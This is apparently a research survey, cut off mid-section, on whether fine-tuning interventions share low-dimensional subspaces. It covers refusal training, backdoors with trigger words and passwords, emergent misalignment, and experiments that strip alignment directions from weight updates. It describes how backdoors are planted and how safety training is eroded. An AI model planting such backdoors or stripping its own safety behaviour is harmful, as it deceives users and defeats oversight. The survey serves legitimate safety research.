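# Shared low-dimensional structure in fine-tuning interventions on language models

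## What is compared, and how overlap is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers fine-tune a model to make it follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, lose particular knowledge or adopt a certain manner. Attackers fine-tune to undo some of this or to add behaviour of their own. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, so fine-tuning could change it in thousands of independent directions. Over the past few years, researchers who look inside fine-tuned models have repeatedly reported that a few directions seem to account for most of the effect. Some studies also report that quite different kinds of fine-tuning change the state along the same few directions.

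If that is right, one defence might protect against several attacks, one attack might remove several defences, and an auditor would know where to look. But calling the structure "small" or "the same" requires a measure and a baseline, and the published numbers are easy to misread.

### Activations, weights and updates

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, each sublayer takes the current vector as input and adds its result back. After the last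 layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

This view of transformers comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because all the layers add to the same vector, a direction found at the output of one layer can be compared with a direction at the input of another. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) calls it a shared coordinate system. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, it has 5,120 entries. Low-dimensional structure in this space is not unique to fine-tuning. *Talking Heads* describes earlier layers writing features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them.

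Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the matrices by which each sublayer multiplies its input, but not its architecture. For one matrix W, the weight update ΔW is W after fine-tuning minus W before. ΔW has the same shape as W, so the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers.

Many experiments train fewer parameters by using low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. With the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 trainable numbers. Such an update has at most eight directions per matrix, whatever the training data. Because the experimenter sets this limit, testing whether fine-tuning produces low-rank updates on its own requires training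 without it.

### The interventions

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, did a simple version of this by fine-tuning base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can easily weaken what the model learned from refusal training.

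Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, usually by training it to do badly on the chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. A model that does badly may still contain the knowledge, so researchers test for relearning by measuring how much further training it takes to bring the ability back.

Persona steering usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model generates text, an experimenter adds or removes an activation direction associated with a character trait, such as recklessness or flattery.

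A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data or by editing the weights directly. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied a varied set of backdoors, including one that makes a model give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country and one that makes a model refuse to help until it gets a password.

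Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely vanished when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that some test questions bring out the misbehaviour far more than others.

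### Extracting a direction, and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take one set of prompts that brings out the behaviour and another that does not, run the model on both, and record the activation h at one layer:

v = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, compute a vector v by subtracting the mean activation on clean prompts from the mean on prompts that contain a trigger. Adding a positive multiple of v to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, steers the model towards the triggered behaviour, and a negative α steers it away. Much of the interest in such vectors goes back to the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction governs refusal in many chat models.

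Averaging throws away everything in which the individual examples differ. To keep it, researchers stack the differences into a matrix, one row for each pair of prompts, and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the v's likewise, and the strengths σ, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. The top few vectors on the activation side then span a subspace for the behaviour. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, put each disallowed request to a model once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policy strictly, and kept two directions. Nadaf ran a model over the same answer, token for token, behind a description of the speaker as dangerously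 reckless and again behind a description of the same speaker as cautious, and kept four.

Sharma and colleagues subtract the average difference before the decomposition, so their subspace describes how the differences vary around their mean and need not contain the difference-of-means direction. The term "refusal subspace" can therefore refer to different objects in different papers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also take directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own direction. They run a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same prompts containing the trigger and keep the ten features whose strength differs most between the two models.

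Once there is a subspace, an experimenter can project it out. Write its k directions as the columns of a matrix B, each of length one and all at right angles. Then

h′ = h − BBᵀh

The product Bᵀh measures how far h extends along each of the k directions, and multiplying by B turns those k numbers back into a vector to subtract from h. If the subspace is spanned by the first two coordinate axes, the vector (3, 4, 12) becomes (0, 0, 12). Projection removes each activation's own component in the subspace, whereas steering with a fixed α shifts every activation by the same amount. The formula also works on weights. Ponkshe and colleagues replace ΔW with ΔW − BBᵀΔW, so the update can no longer change the matrix's output along the removed directions.

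### Reading, writing and stable rank

SVD can also be applied to ΔW itself, which gives one subspace of inputs and one of outputs. If a matrix W maps an input a to Wa, each term σuvᵀ of the update adds σ(vᵀa)u to the output, where vᵀa is the component of the input along v. The right singular vectors v are therefore the directions the update reads from the input, and the left singular vectors u are the directions it writes to the output.

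Which of the two lies in the residual stream depends on the matrix. In Ruscio and Thompson's classification, the query and key matrices of attention read from the residual stream, and the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write to it. The value matrix and the first MLP matrix also read from it, but their outputs return to it only through another matrix.

Authors make different choices here, and the labels are treacherous. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) uses the top 16 left singular vectors of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares right singular vectors. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) the left ones are the inputs, because there the vectors multiply the matrix from the other side. Nor does a result on one side carry over to the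 other. When Nadaf projected a persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment did not appear; projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradient, so that the writing matrices could not move along it, made no difference. (The two runs also trained different sets of matrices, so the contrast is not perfectly clean.)

How many directions does an update use? There is no single answer, because an update can have a few strong singular values and a great many weak ones. Stable rank is one common summary:

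stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

An update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has 101 directions. Its energy (the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values) is 100 + 100 = 200. Dividing this by the largest squared singular value, 10², gives a stable rank of 2. That fairly describes how far the strongest direction dominates, but two directions are not enough to approximate the update well, because keeping only the top two would discard 99 of the 200 units of energy, nearly half.

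A stable rank should also be compared with the value expected from noise. For a pure-noise matrix with m rows and n columns, that value is about mn/(√m + √n)², or 250 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, according to Altaf (2026) in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Falling below the noise value is a weak test, since pretrained weights do so too. Altaf also finds that different measures of rank give sharply different results for the same real update.

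### Overlap

To compare two subspaces, find the pair of vectors, one from each, with the smallest angle between them. Then find the next smallest angle among vectors at right angles to that first pair, and carry on until the smaller subspace runs out. These are the principal angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on. In practice one SVD gives them all: put perpendicular unit vectors for the two subspaces into the columns of matrices A and B, and the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. For two subspaces of dimension k, the overlap is the mean squared cosine,

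overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

which is also the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, divided by k. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when they coincide.

Suppose two 2-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space have principal cosines of 0.8 and 0.6. Their overlap is the mean of the squared cosines, 0.64 and 0.36, which is 0.5. Two random subspaces of dimension k in d dimensions have an average overlap of k/d, here 2/1,000 or 0.002, so the observed overlap is 250 times the random baseline. That ratio alone would mislead a reader, because on average only half the squared length of a vector drawn at random from either subspace lies in the other.

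Definitions vary a little. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.7 in this example. When the two subspaces differ in dimension, Sharma and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues divide by the smaller dimension, so that a small subspace lying wholly inside a large one scores 1. The random baseline is then the larger dimension divided by d, which can be large. For example, two random 500-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space overlap at about 0.5.

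### Why a large multiple is weak evidence

Multiples of chance can mislead, partly because the random baseline shrinks as the model gets wider. An overlap of 0.5 between two planes is 250 times chance in 1,000 dimensions and 1,250 times chance in 5,000, though half of each plane is unshared in both cases. Small multiples can mislead too. Ruscio and Thompson point out that an update with twice its random share in a 50-dimensional subspace, in a model of width 4,096, still has only 2.4% of its energy there.

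The larger problem is that random directions are a weak baseline. Everything a model computes passes through the same weights, and its activations are concentrated in a small part of the available space, so almost any two things measured inside one model will look similar compared with random directions. In Nadaf's measurements, persona subspaces from four unrelated domains, including code and extreme sports, had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the random baseline of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. But the same procedure applied to a contrast in style instead of persona gave 0.801, more than a thousand times the baseline.

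As Nadaf says, style ought to score high, since a formal register looks much the same in medicine as in code. We can't use the multiple of the random value alone to distinguish that sort of sharing from a more interesting one. Nadaf's better argument is a direct comparison, in which the core shared by the persona subspaces overlaps with the core shared by the style subspaces at only 0.182. Even this overlap is more than a hundred times the random value, though Nadaf considers the two cores distinct.

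A matched control replaces noise with a comparison that differs only in the property under test. For a claim about harmful fine-tuning, the control is a harmless fine-tune of the same model, with the same settings and amount of training. Altaf compared updates from instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code in this way, and found that the top 16 left singular vectors of updates on different data overlapped four to six times more than random subspaces would. Two harmful fine-tunes would therefore have to overlap more than harmless pairs do before the overlap could be attributed to harm. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for this excess among updates from alignment, harmful answers and maths problems, and found the strongest overlap between the harmful answers and the maths. In activation space, Zhang and colleagues likewise compared the overlap between training and test prompts against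 baselines from other activations as well as random vectors.

Overlap also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, and no control corrects for this. Altaf trained a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then trained it again with a random half of the pairs reversed, so that there was no net preference to learn. The real run had an overlap of 0.27 with this sham run and 0.28 with a second real run. The plain cosine between whole updates keeps the sign, and it did distinguish the two, at 0.040 for the sham run and 0.084 for the second real run.

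### Three claims to keep apart

Studies of these interventions make three claims that sound alike. The weakest is that one intervention is low-dimensional, which is supported by a spectrum of singular values or by showing that the behaviour disappears when one or two directions are removed. A stronger claim is that several interventions share a subspace, which requires measuring their overlap and comparing it with matched controls. The claim that matters most for safety is that the shared subspace causes the behaviour. Only an experiment that changes the subspace and measures the effect on the behaviour can support this claim.

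Each of these claims can be true without the next. Two backdoors might occupy one direction each, with those directions orthogonal, and two subspaces might overlap in directions that affect neither behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues write of their shared features that "overlap alone does not imply causality", so they also suppress those features when the trigger is present and amplify them when it is absent.

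Experiments by Sharma and colleagues show that the overlap between two subspaces does not reliably predict the effect of removing one of them. Their subspaces for different categories of refusal overlap at 0.27 to 0.67 on average, depending on the model, compared with roughly 0.0005 for random subspaces. Yet projecting out one category's subspace barely affected some categories with high overlap and strongly affected some with low overlap. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly changed the model's decisions about sexual requests, but removing the subspace for sexual requests had little effect on its decisions about deceptive ones. Overlap is symmetric by definition, so it cannot explain this difference.

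Even when removing a subspace has the expected effect, its shared directions may not be responsible. Projecting out the whole subspace removes its shared and private directions together, so crediting the shared part requires removing that part alone, as Sharma and colleagues do for several pairs of categories. Removal can also change behaviour simply by damaging the model, so it needs its own matched control. Nadaf's random subspace had as many directions as the persona subspace but was not matched for how much of the activations lies in it, which is usually very little for a random subspace.

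## Surveys of weight updates across many models

Public repositories hold thousands of fine-tuned models, and decomposing their weights requires no training data or prompts. Weights are therefore the natural place to look for low-dimensional structure across many models. However, surveying weights this way also makes it easy to mistake a property of all trained networks for an effect of one kind of training.

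### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

The largest survey, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), also makes the boldest claim. It covers over 1,200 networks, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers (image models built much like language models), 50 fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B and 177 versions of GPT-2. It concludes that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace at each layer, whatever their training data or starting weights.

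Their algorithm stacks the corresponding weight matrices from all the models, subtracts a mean, and applies SVD. It keeps the smallest number of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the variance, and records each model as the mean plus its coefficients along those directions. In its simplest form this is principal component analysis. For the Mistral adapters, which have rank 16, they treat the two LoRA factors separately. Each A factor has 16 rows, so stacking 500 adapters gives a matrix with 8,000 rows per layer.

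In every layer, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the variance. Kaushik and colleagues plot a reference curve for independent subspaces, which shows the result expected if each model learned its own directions. The real curves fall far more steeply. However, any family of related models would produce steeper curves than this reference, so it has the same weakness as a random baseline for overlap.

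A better test uses adapters that played no part in finding the directions. Kaushik and colleagues held out nine tasks, projected those adapters onto a subspace built from others, and scored the answers by Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The original adapters scored 73.7. The projected ones scored 55.8 with a subspace from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. So the subspace carries over to new tasks, although the continued improvement suggests that tasks still add useful directions well after the first 50. As a control, they projected the adapters onto the leftover directions, which gave much worse results. But the leftover directions hold less of the variance by construction, so almost any collection of matrices would pass this test.

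They also prove a theorem. Treat each task's ideal solution as a random vector, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the strengths of the principal directions of its distribution. With T tasks, the distance between the estimated and the true k-dimensional subspace is, with high probability, at most

(2 / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)) × (a term that shrinks as 1/√T + a term for imperfect training)

Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the first term. But the bound requires only a gap in strength after the k-th direction, and the later directions can have any strength that leaves a gap. For example, a distribution spread almost evenly over a thousand directions, with a slight drop after the sixteenth, meets this requirement. Kaushik and colleagues note that the theorem concerns how well one can estimate a shared subspace and does not imply that a low-rank one exists.

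### What a common starting point could explain

The 50 Llama models descend from one pretrained model, so each of their matrices is W₀ + ΔW, with the same W₀ and usually a small ΔW. An analysis of whole weights will find W₀ in all of them unless the centring step takes it out. Subtracting the average matrix would do that, and this is the operation in the proposition by which Kaushik and colleagues connect their theorem to weights. The simplest form of their algorithm, though, subtracts a single average vector from every column of every matrix, which leaves nearly all of W₀ in place. (They list this among the ways in which the algorithm departs from the theory. A second form, which decomposes both sides of the matrix, does subtract the average matrix.)

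A shared initialization could affect the adapters too. LoRA training begins with B at zero and A at random. If all 500 runs drew the same random A and training moved it only moderately, the 8,000 rows would form 16 clusters. Subtracting the overall average would then leave 15 strong directions even if the tasks had nothing in common, which is close enough to "16 or fewer" to be a concern. This may not be what happened, and it could not by itself explain structure in B, but checking takes little compute. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026), a study of adapters trained separately on different clients' data, describes a suitable control in which each adapter is trained once from an identical A and once from an independently drawn one, with the data, batch order and dropout held fixed.

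The same weight update can also be factored in many ways. Doubling B and halving A leaves ΔW = BA unchanged, as does inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them, but the principal directions of the stacked factors can change. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the particular factors that training produced, and name analyzing ΔW itself as the alternative. The collections are not quite as varied as their sizes suggest. Many of the GPT-2 models belong to one series, GPT2SP, and their names differ mainly in the software project, such as Moodle or Jira.

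Comparing networks trained independently from scratch would answer most of this. For transformers this comparison is hard, because two of them can contain the same neurons in a different order, and the algorithm does not realign them. Kaushik and colleagues did analyse nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. When they rebuilt held-out models from directions that kept 80% of the variance, average accuracy was 77.9%, against 81.0% for the originals. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because they pooled all the small image filters in a layer before decomposing them. A 3 by 3 filter is a vector of nine numbers, so the shared subspace lies in a nine-dimensional space. The result shows that image filters resemble one another, which researchers already knew, but leaves open how networks combine thousands of channels.

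The 20 3D models trained from scratch are a closer test, since each has ordinary weight matrices and learned a different shape. Reconstruction still raised the average error against the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087, even though the basis included the model being reconstructed and kept 95% of the variance.

*Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as data that generative models can produce, cites the survey but calls the discovery "still preliminary". *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) is based on a narrower hypothesis, that adapters of one pretrained model share a low-rank subspace when their tasks are similar. The Mistral results fit this hypothesis reasonably well, but they give no reason to think that refusal training and a backdoor, for example, share more structure than any two fine-tunes of the same model.

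### Rank compared with noise

LoRA limits the rank of an update in advance, so Altaf trained all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. Altaf then compared the resulting weight change, ΔW, with a noise baseline, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

How much an instruction-tuning update differs from random noise depends on the measure. If rank is the number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest, the update has 97% of full rank and noise has 99.6%, so the update looks almost random. But stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. Raising the count's arbitrary cut-off from 1% to 10% of the largest value widens the gap between the update and noise from 2% to 18%.

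Both descriptions are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, seven times the share in noise, but capturing 90% of the energy takes 54% of the available directions. A survey of rank-16 adapters cannot detect such a tail, because training limits each adapter's weight updates to rank 16.

Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia, code and scrambled text, with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens, to test whether the shape was related to instructions. The preference runs started from the instruction-tuned model and used a lower learning rate and a single pass through their data. The table gives averages over the model's matrices, with the first three measures as percentages of the maximum rank.

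| Matrix (Qwen2.5-0.5B, from Altaf) | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Directions holding 90% of energy | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from Wikipedia with words scrambled | 94.1% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
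| Update from DPO | 96.6% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Update from DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The update from instruction tuning does not have a distinctive shape compared with the updates from training on Wikipedia or code. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the data did affect the shape, with the Wikipedia update the most concentrated, the code update the least, and the instruction update in between. Preference training also produced updates of almost the same shape whether the model was trained on real preferences or on data with half the labels swapped, even though the first model picked the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, which is chance level.

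Training on the scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, with 21% of the energy in a single direction on SmolLM2, even though the text offers little to learn beyond word frequencies. Altaf tested whether the update simply pushed the model towards common words, but the instruction and code updates also line up with word frequency, so the result remains unexplained. At the least, it suggests that a concentrated update is not reliable evidence of precise or purposeful learning.

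Updates with similar shapes can still have different directions. Altaf's repeated runs give a rough estimate of how much directional overlap comes from the shared starting model. On Qwen, the top 16 left singular vectors of two runs overlapped at 0.26 to 0.32 when the runs used different samples and seeds but the same kind of data, and at 0.20 to 0.22 when they used different kinds of data. Most of the overlap between two instruction-tuned models therefore also appeared between an instruction-tuned model and one trained on code. The kind of data mattered much more on SmolLM2, where overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 for the same kind and 0.12 to 0.13 for different kinds, so no single baseline fits every model.

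### Released models, and a mistaken pair

These training runs used only about two million tokens per pass through the data, so Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The pairs include ordinary chat models, the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 (an open model with public training data), and models specialized for code and mathematics. In every pair, the stable rank of the update was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

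Rounding may have affected the most extreme of these values. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits, so rounding can erase a very small update. Only 13% of the update's directions in OLMo 2's preference stage, and 3% in its reinforcement learning stage, were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Altaf's first training runs kept the weights in this format, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed.

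A check by Altaf found that the released instruction-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B does not descend from the main release of the base model. The cosine between their weights is 0.00, so they do not share an initialisation. The true parent is a mid-training checkpoint published on a separate branch. Subtracting the wrong parent still gives a difference with a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% for the real update and far below the 33.6% for noise.

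The weight difference between two models can be concentrated in a few directions after training on encyclopedia articles, code or nonsense, so concentration is not evidence of safety training. It is not even evidence that one model is a fine-tune of the other. An auditor may still be able to use the strongest singular vectors to detect what a fine-tune added, but finding out whether those directions are specific to safety requires experiments that edit them. Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

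### Rotated singular vectors

Another group of studies decomposes the full matrix W before and after post-training instead of the update. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two descendants, one tuned on instructions and one trained to imitate long chains of reasoning. They found two regularities. Post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor α throughout the model (the attention output matrices of the reasoning model were an exception, with larger factors). It also rotated the left and right singular vectors in nearly the same way. If W = UΣVᵀ before training, then afterwards

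W ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

with one rotation Q for both sides. They found neither pattern between the base model and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining.

He and Cao then replaced the instruction-tuned model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 85.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy on the harder science questions of GPQA fell from 30.4% to 26.0%. Using singular values from the differently pretrained model reduced both scores to zero. In a second experiment, they kept the post-trained left singular vectors in the attention matrices but restored the base model's right ones, and the model produced nonsense. Applying the left vectors' rotation to the right vectors brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5%. They infer that what a model learns in post-training lies in the coordinated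 rotation, while rescaling acts like a temperature setting, which makes the model's output more or less decisive.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also report negligible changes in the singular values of the query, key and value matrices after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The first also finds that the two methods rotate the singular vectors in much the same way.

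How surprising is any of this? An update cannot move a singular value by more than the update's own largest singular value, so a small update of any kind leaves the main ones almost unchanged. Coordinated rotation also has a mundane explanation. Write the update in the base model's singular vectors, as E = UᵀΔWV. By standard perturbation theory, to first order, it mixes the i-th and j-th vectors by an amount common to both sides,

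(Eᵢⱼ + Eⱼᵢ) / 2(σⱼ − σᵢ)

while the two sides differ by only

(Eᵢⱼ − Eⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ + σᵢ)

For neighbouring singular values of 10 and 9.9, the first denominator is about 0.2 in size and the second is 19.9, so for a typical E the common rotation is about a hundred times larger than the difference. A large weight matrix has many such close neighbours. Any small change, including a random one, should therefore rotate both sides nearly together, and undoing the rotation on only one side should severely degrade the model's performance. A random update of the same size would test this explanation, but a differently pretrained model does not.

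*GRRR* (2026) covers 29 post-training steps in released models and finds that the singular values are almost unchanged, even after large updates. One of its measures is the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after each step, which depends mostly on the largest values. For example, if the values change from (10, 1, 1) to (10, 2, 2), the cosine is still 0.99 even though two of the three values have doubled.

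Altaf ran a random control for the singular values, though not for the rotation, to check an earlier argument by Wu and colleagues. They had found that post-training barely changes the effective rank of W, a measure of how evenly its singular values are spread, and took this to mean that post-training is superficial. Altaf added a random update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. Effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. With another update that had exactly the singular values of the real one but random directions, the model scored 5.8%. The real update produces an instruct model that scores 64.5%, though with a different prompt format. Two updates with identical singular values can therefore have opposite effects on what a model can do, so no measure of rank can identify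 the cause of a behaviour, even when carefully compared with noise.

### Which directions updates favour

Relating weight updates to behaviour requires measuring their directions. Ruscio and Thompson did this for 14 aligned models and their bases, using two 50-dimensional reference subspaces. One contains the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most. The other, the prediction subspace, contains the directions that the unembedding amplifies most when producing next-token scores. Updates to the query and key matrices had 2.08 times the share of energy expected by chance in the input subspace. Updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream had only 1.10 times the share expected by chance in the prediction subspace, so alignment only slightly favoured the directions that most strongly affect the next token.

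The same pattern appears without alignment. Between two late pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a small open model, the share of the query and key matrix updates in the input subspace was 3.30 times what would be expected at random. Ruscio and Thompson then continued training the model in three ways from the same point. This share was 6.91 times random for further training on ordinary text, 3.52 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.74 for DPO. In the writing matrices, the share in the prediction subspace was 1.42 times random for all three. The figure of 6.91 is probably inflated because the input directions came from the same corpus, and the DPO run did not reliably learn its preferences. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the pattern is a general feature of late training.

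Two updates can have equal shares in a 50-dimensional subspace and still differ greatly. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same reasoning data with six losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the bad examples produced nearly the same update, with cosines of at least 0.97. DPO moved the weights in an orthogonal subspace and produced the most accurate model, scoring 93.5% on GSM8K against 87% to 88%. The choice of loss alone can therefore determine whether two updates are nearly identical or orthogonal.

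Updates can also work outside the places where they usually fall. When Ruscio and Thompson confined LoRA to the query and key matrices, it achieved 83% of the improvement from adapting every group of matrices. When they confined it to the writing matrices, it achieved 98%, with most of the update still outside the prediction subspace.

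## Experiments that edit weight updates

Researchers have tested what the directions in a weight update do by removing some of them, setting individual weights to zero, subtracting one fine-tune from another, and restricting updates during training. One thorough study found no directions specific to safety. In another, deleting five to ten weights per million removed much of a model's ability to write harmful answers.

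### Keeping and removing alignment directions

Several defences rely on the assumption that the main directions of an alignment update (aligned weights minus base weights) affect safety and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on five models with public base and aligned versions: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they took the top k left singular vectors of the alignment update as a candidate safety subspace, and varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

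They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. From each new update they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace,

ΔW′ = UUᵀΔW

where the columns of U are the k directions, and added it back to the aligned model. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update. The energy-kept ratio, ‖UUᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖², measures the share of the update's energy that survives. It rose in a straight line with k, at the same rate for both updates. Two controls gave the same line: one drew k of the alignment update's singular vectors at random, and the other took the vectors from a random matrix.

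Updates with equal energy had different effects. The table compares keeping the top quarter of an alignment update's directions with keeping a random quarter. Maths accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of answers to dangerous requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model (from Ponkshe and colleagues) | Maths: before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update | Harm: before | Random quarter | Top quarter | Full update |
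|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

The top directions strengthened harmful learning in all five models and maths learning in four. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that a model's behaviour is simply sensitive to these directions, whatever it is learning.

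The two 7B models fit this reading less well. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness and the random quarter 10%, while for maths the figures were 40% and 30%. This suggests that the top quarter is somewhat specific to harm, but the difference may be noise, because both quarters of the same model scored 1.91 for harmfulness when the training data mixed maths with harmful answers. The scores have no error bars, and many of the differences in maths are a single percentage point.

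The mixture, 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, was mainly for the opposite test. Here Ponkshe and colleagues removed the candidate subspace from the update, hoping to lose the harm and keep the maths. Both fell together. Removing the top directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so aiming at the alignment directions was worse than aiming at nothing. (This result rests on the plotted curves. The accompanying tables carry the caption for the keeping experiment, and their scores rise with k, as keeping would produce.)

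Several checks support these findings. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed flat, so the edits were not just damaging the models. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 3% to 6%. A Llama 3.2 1B that the team had made safer with DPO behaved the same way. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, also produced no separation. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts in activation space.

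But the choice of candidate subspace limits this conclusion. An alignment update contains everything a model learned between its base and chat versions, including how to follow instructions, so its largest directions should be useful for many things. The team's own safety-tuned models avoid this problem but were still not very safe. Safety tuning lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat model. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using the largest directions of an available update as a stand-in for safety, but weaker evidence against the existence of any safety-specific directions.

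Ponkshe and colleagues do not regard activation steering as a counterexample. Steering shows that a direction controls refusal in one fixed model. The defences they criticise work only if that direction is specific to safety and keeps controlling refusal during further training.

### A sparse set of weights behind harmful answers

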